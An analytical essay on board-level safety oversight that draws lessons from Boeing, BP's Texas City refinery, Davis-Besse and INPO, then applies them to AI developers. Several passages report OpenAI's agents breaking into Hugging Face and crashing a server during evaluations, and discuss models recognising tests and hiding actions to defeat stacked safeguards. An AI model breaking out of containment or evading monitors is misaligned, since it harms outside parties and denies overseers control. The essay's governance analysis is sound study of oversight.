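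Boeing had set up an Aerospace Safety Committee on its board in 2019, and the shareholder settlement gave the committee a broad remit and required managers to report to it. Boeing also agreed to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years, through which engineers doing certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could raise concerns. The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, so these concerns still go to a manager before the board.

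Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described how the reformed board worked. The table compares that board with the one she described in 2021.

| | In 2018 | From 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for airplane safety | None | At least 23 meetings in 31 months |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed every time |
| News of a serious incident | When managers chose | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
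| Directors with relevant experience | No requirement | At least three |
| Chair and chief executive | One person | Two people |

The requirement for three experienced directors probably had the least effect. Experience in any one of aviation, engineering or product safety qualifies a director, so Muilenburg, Calhoun and Kellner would already have met the requirement in 2018. Boeing's directors had no reason to ask about safety regularly and did not receive reports that would have prompted questions.

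### The door plug as a test of the reforms

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, with eight minor injuries, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug to repair faulty rivets from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, and Boeing could not find a record of the job.

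Shareholders sued again, arguing that a company that reforms after one disaster and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) called this "repeat offender" litigation. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, writing that the shareholders' own complaint described a board that was attentive to safety.

The board had received reports on every factor that contributed to the accident. Managers told the directors about defects in Spirit's parts, repairs to earlier work, gaps in manufacturing records, and the loss of experienced workers after the pandemic. In June 2023 the safety committee learned that repair work had risen by 2.4% since 2022. In October the board approved $100 million to support Spirit. On December 7, about four weeks before the accident, the committee learned that employees had filed fewer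 safety reports in 2023 than in 2022. The drop could have meant that the factory had fewer problems or that workers had become less willing to report them.

Zurn found that none of this warned the directors of continuing violations of law or of a coming disaster, and that much of it was unrelated to the door plug. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and colleagues, 2026), she agreed with Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Nelles and two of her co-authors represented Boeing in the case, but their summary matches the opinion.

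This seems legally right, because a rule that used thorough reports against directors would encourage them to ask for fewer. But it is a rather discouraging description of oversight. Before the crashes, the directors heard too little about safety. By 2023 they heard a great deal, but could not easily tell which of several dozen moderate problems would lead to a hole in a plane. A rise of 2.4% in repairs is an average over many aircraft. A director who wanted to know whether the system worked could have picked one plane, asked for the record of every repair on it, and had someone check the record against the plane.

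The reforms did not prevent a basic manufacturing error that could have killed everyone on board, though the accident does not prove that they failed. Without them, Boeing might have had a worse accident, or the same one sooner. The board could also point to cases in which the company had lowered or delayed its production targets.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contractors working in and around temporary trailers nearby.

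BP's board already had an ethics and environment committee that covered safety, chaired by Walter Massey, a physicist. It therefore did not have the main gap that Boeing's board had in 2018. After an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP's directors set up an independent panel to assess how well the company oversaw safety at its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the 11-member panel, which included an admiral with nuclear experience, a trade unionist and an expert on software safety.

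The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries. Its main finding was that BP had tracked personal safety, which covers falls, burns, car accidents and other common injuries, but had paid much less attention to process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment. BP's injury rates had improved a good deal. According to the panel's statement, quoted by CBS News, BP's managers took this as a sign that the refineries were under control.

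Injury rates are a tempting measure of safety because boards can track them every month, while explosions are too rare to track that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly run refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a well-run one has a 0.1% chance. Five badly run refineries would have about a 78% chance of going five years without an explosion (0.99²⁵), compared with about 98% for five well-run ones. Five years without an explosion is therefore weak evidence that a company's refineries are well run. To judge that, a director would have to look at more frequent problems that can lead to explosions, such as failed alarms, overdue inspections and small leaks.

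People at Texas City knew that the refinery was dangerous. A consultants' survey finished about two months before the explosion found that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the CSB concluded BP had known of safety lapses there years earlier, and that the panel thought executives relied too heavily on safety statistics from the refineries. The company's leaders mostly saw the improving figures.

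An AI developer can make the same mistake with refusals. Testers can easily count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and developers have become good at raising that figure. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to trick into misbehaving than its predecessor. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A director who followed only test results like these would not have learned about the break-in.

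#### What BP's board did next

The panel asked BP's board to monitor how the company carried out its recommendations, engage an independent monitor for at least five years, and report publicly on progress every year, according to Chemical Processing. The CSB also asked BP to appoint an additional director with expertise in process safety. Its chair, Carolyn Merritt, blamed the company's leadership, writing that "safety culture is created at the top" in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (2007).

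BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted the criticism, saying "BP gets it", Petroleum News reported. The board hired L. Duane Wilson, a former panel member, as its independent monitor for the refineries.

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting the rig on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

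The board responded seriously to Texas City, but mostly at refineries, because the panel had studied those. Wilson had no mandate to inspect oil rigs. The refineries may well have become safer under his monitoring, but the disaster in the Gulf shows that directors can fix the part of a company where the last accident happened and leave a similar weakness elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has its clearest power over releases, while the company's worst known incident happened during testing.

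Frank "Skip" Bowman, the admiral on the panel, was the sort of director the CSB had wanted. He joined BP's board in November 2010, almost seven months after the blowout. He had testified to Congress on Texas City in 2007 as both a member of the panel and head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association (*Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*).

### The hole at Davis-Besse

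On March 5, 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse happened to find a hole in the lid. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel across an area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held back the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

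The industry had known about the hazard for years. In 1993, plant operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether leaking nozzles could severely corrode a reactor's lid. They decided it was unlikely because someone would notice a leak first, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. People at Davis-Besse did notice acid deposits on the lid, but they treated them as something to clean up. The deposits also hid the metal underneath.

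The missed chances were ordinary, according to working notes by the regulator's investigators (NRC, 2002). Several people took part in cleaning the lid without raising concerns. A problem report from 1996 became one of the ten oldest on file before anyone resolved it. The company put off cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect. A former vice president had seen video of the lid taken before cleaning, but did not see the video taken afterwards until autumn 2001. A photograph of the rusty deposits also reached the NRC's resident inspector in 2000.

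The firmest objection came from the regulator, the NRC, whose staff prepared an order in 2001 to shut Davis-Besse by December 31 for an inspection because similar plants had cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, resisted and said the reactor could run safely until the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Under this compromise, the reactor ran for almost seven weeks past the proposed deadline with the hole in its lid.

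It is much harder to say what FirstEnergy's directors knew. The NRC's task force set out to evaluate the regulator's own processes (Howell, 2002, *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*), so it had little reason to investigate the board. The case is therefore better evidence about the system around a board than about the directors.

That system became strict once the hole was public. FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval, as the regulator stated in a letter to the plant's operator (NRC, 2002), and the plant stayed shut for two years. Senior NRC managers also endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. OpenAI, by contrast, did not need anyone's permission to resume its evaluations after the server crash of July 4, 2026.

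### INPO and peer pressure among nuclear companies

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and watch how people work. INPO then grades the plant and presents the results to the company's chief executive. The grades are not public, but other chief executives in the industry learn them, and a bad grade can raise the plant's insurance costs.

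INPO can also go to a company's board. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a recovery plan, but INPO considered it inadequate and blamed the company's top management. The chairman and the president left soon afterwards. The directors would have had difficulty reaching INPO's conclusion alone, since most of what they knew about the plant came from those two men.

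The companies put up with this partly because they share the cost of an accident. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every other reactor must contribute, with a maximum of over $100 million per reactor. A company that runs its plant well can therefore lose a lot of money because another company was careless. All of them would also suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power.

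The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did not catch the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Its reviewers were experts who visited regularly, but they worked in the same industry that had concluded in 1993 that someone would notice a leak in time. Peers are better at noticing that a plant is run worse than their own than at noticing a mistake everybody makes. The two AI researchers on OpenAI's safety committee might likewise miss mistakes that are common among AI developers.

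### What recurs in the three cases

In all three cases, people in the organisation had seen signs of the problem well before the accident. They mostly lacked an easy way to report an odd observation so that it would reach a director and make sense to them. The OpenAI team that noticed its agents' messages in May 2026 was in much the same position.

The measures that reassured managers were also poor guides to the worst risks. BP watched injury rates, Boeing's reformed board received figures on defects and repairs across the factory, and Davis-Besse's managers relied on their expectation that leaks would be obvious. A director could have confirmed that every one of these measures was accurate without getting any closer to discovering the hazard.

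No director publicly objected before any of the accidents, as far as the investigations show. Most of them probably did not know what to object to, though they may have been timid. Research on why directors stay silent is useful only when a director already has a doubt.

The boards' structures differed. Boeing had no safety committee in 2018, while BP had one in 2005. By 2024 Boeing had a committee of experts that met about every six weeks. FirstEnergy had a licensing regulator and INPO as well as a board. These differences make it hard to blame all of the failures on one missing structure, or to expect one new structure to prevent the next. As with risk functions at banks, the outcome seems to depend on whether someone with enough standing uses the structure to look for problems.

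### What cases chosen for their failures cannot show

Investigators study companies that had accidents, which makes features common across the industry look like causes. Suppose 80 of 100 manufacturers have no safety committee on their boards, and disasters occur at four of those 80 and at one of the 20 with a committee. The disaster rate is 5% in both groups, so the committee made no difference in this example. But a study of only the five companies that had disasters would find that 80% lacked a committee.

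The three cases are also too few to show how often boards succeed. A director's question may prevent an explosion without anyone writing a report about it. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. Once they know that a door plug came off, they can pick out the reports about repairs and missing records from thousands of pages, but the directors had to read those pages without knowing which ones mattered.

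It is just as difficult to tell whether reform worked, because disasters are rare. A company that forms a new committee but changes nothing else will usually go several years without another disaster, and the committee will get the credit. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who oversaw the pension fund that led the first Boeing lawsuit, said he hoped the settlement would help protect the public from another tragedy, according to Carrier Management. Two years without an accident after the settlement would not have shown that it did, and the door plug failure shows only that the reforms were not enough.

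Cases like these are still useful for understanding how oversight fails. They show that injury rates can look good while the risk of an explosion grows, but not how often this happens. A safety committee can use that knowledge to decide what to ask. It should be much more careful about copying another company's committee structure and expecting the same effect.

### How far the comparison carries to AI developers

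Of the three industries, nuclear power has the most complete safety system, and so it differs most from AI.

| | American nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A licence, and a regulator that can order a shutdown | No licence |
| Ways to fail | Catalogued over decades, though incompletely | New ones can appear with each model |
| Measures of safety | Many in common, such as unplanned shutdowns | Few that all developers accept |
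| Cost of another company's accident | A legal share of the damages | No legal share |
| Peer inspection | Regular visits from INPO | No equivalent |

A regulator can share responsibility for a safety decision with a board. FirstEnergy could not restart Davis-Besse without the NRC's agreement, so its directors did not have to decide alone whether it was safe. Directors at an AI developer have no regulator to share the decision to launch, so their own judgment matters more. They are also easier to pressure, because a chief executive can say that the board alone is holding up a launch. But regulators do not always provide an independent check. The NRC did not issue the shutdown order it had drafted for Davis-Besse, and the FAA delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

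The comparison is also weaker because AI hazards change faster. Reactor lids corrode in roughly the same way at every plant of the same type, so a lesson from one plant stays useful at others for decades, whereas a lesson about how one AI model evades its monitors may be out of date within a year. Boards can more safely borrow lessons about people, because staff will probably keep treating strange results as routine and resuming tests too soon, whatever the models can do.

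An INPO for AI would also have to deal with competition between its members, which utilities mostly avoided. When INPO started, most American utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer from Georgia could inspect a plant in Ohio without learning anything that would take its customers away. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and their training methods are valuable secrets. Anthropic's engineers would be among the best placed to spot a weakness in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI would have good reason not to let them in. The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 avoid this problem because they do not build competing models, but they lack INPO's leverage because OpenAI invited them and decides what they can see.

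Shared liability would change developers' incentives more than peer review alone. If Anthropic and Google had owed part of the bill for the Hugging Face attack, they would have had a strong financial reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its agents. Without shared liability, they have less reason to care about a competitor's mistakes, because an accident might bring new regulation for everyone but might also send them the competitor's customers.

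### David Robinson's proposal to run laboratories like nuclear plants

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for AI companies to learn from nuclear power. His essay in *The Atlantic* was titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reported that Robinson had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

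Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and that more capable models have made this approach too dangerous. Nuclear plants and busy airports plan slowly and use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, 2026). He also thinks that a major loss of control over AI would do more harm than a single nuclear meltdown (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

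OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson acknowledged that he was still working out how to put the idea into practice.

Almost any safety measure that takes time raises the serious concern that a careful American developer would lose its lead to a less careful competitor, perhaps in China. Many people will object on these grounds, but some of the nuclear industry's habits take very little time. The best objection is that nobody yet knows how to build the layers. Nuclear engineers can add a second pump because they know what a pump does and how it breaks. Robinson worries that models may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, and a second test of the same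 kind would do little to solve that.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts by a model to escape. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if once in 1,000 attempts the model finds a way to hide what it is doing that defeats all three, the overall failure rate is about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it. Engineers at nuclear plants also worry about shared causes of failure, such as a flood that knocks out every backup generator, but a model, unlike a flood, can look for a weakness that its safeguards share.

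This objection is strong against the idea that nuclear methods could make a very capable model safe, but much weaker against the idea that they could have prevented OpenAI's accidents in 2026, several of which involved ordinary mistakes. The company's monitors were not running on the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face, and a checklist could have caught that before the tests began. Staff resumed the evaluations three days after agents had crashed a server. In an industry with nuclear habits, operators would normally have to explain such a failure to someone outside their team before restarting, and people know how to run a workplace that way.

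A board could adopt this part of Robinson's proposal without waiting for a regulator or a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI's safety committee could require that after any containment failure, tests stay stopped until someone who does not report to the testing team has found the cause and told the committee. OpenAI would have lost some days of testing if it had followed this rule on July 4, and the attack on Hugging Face began a week after that date.
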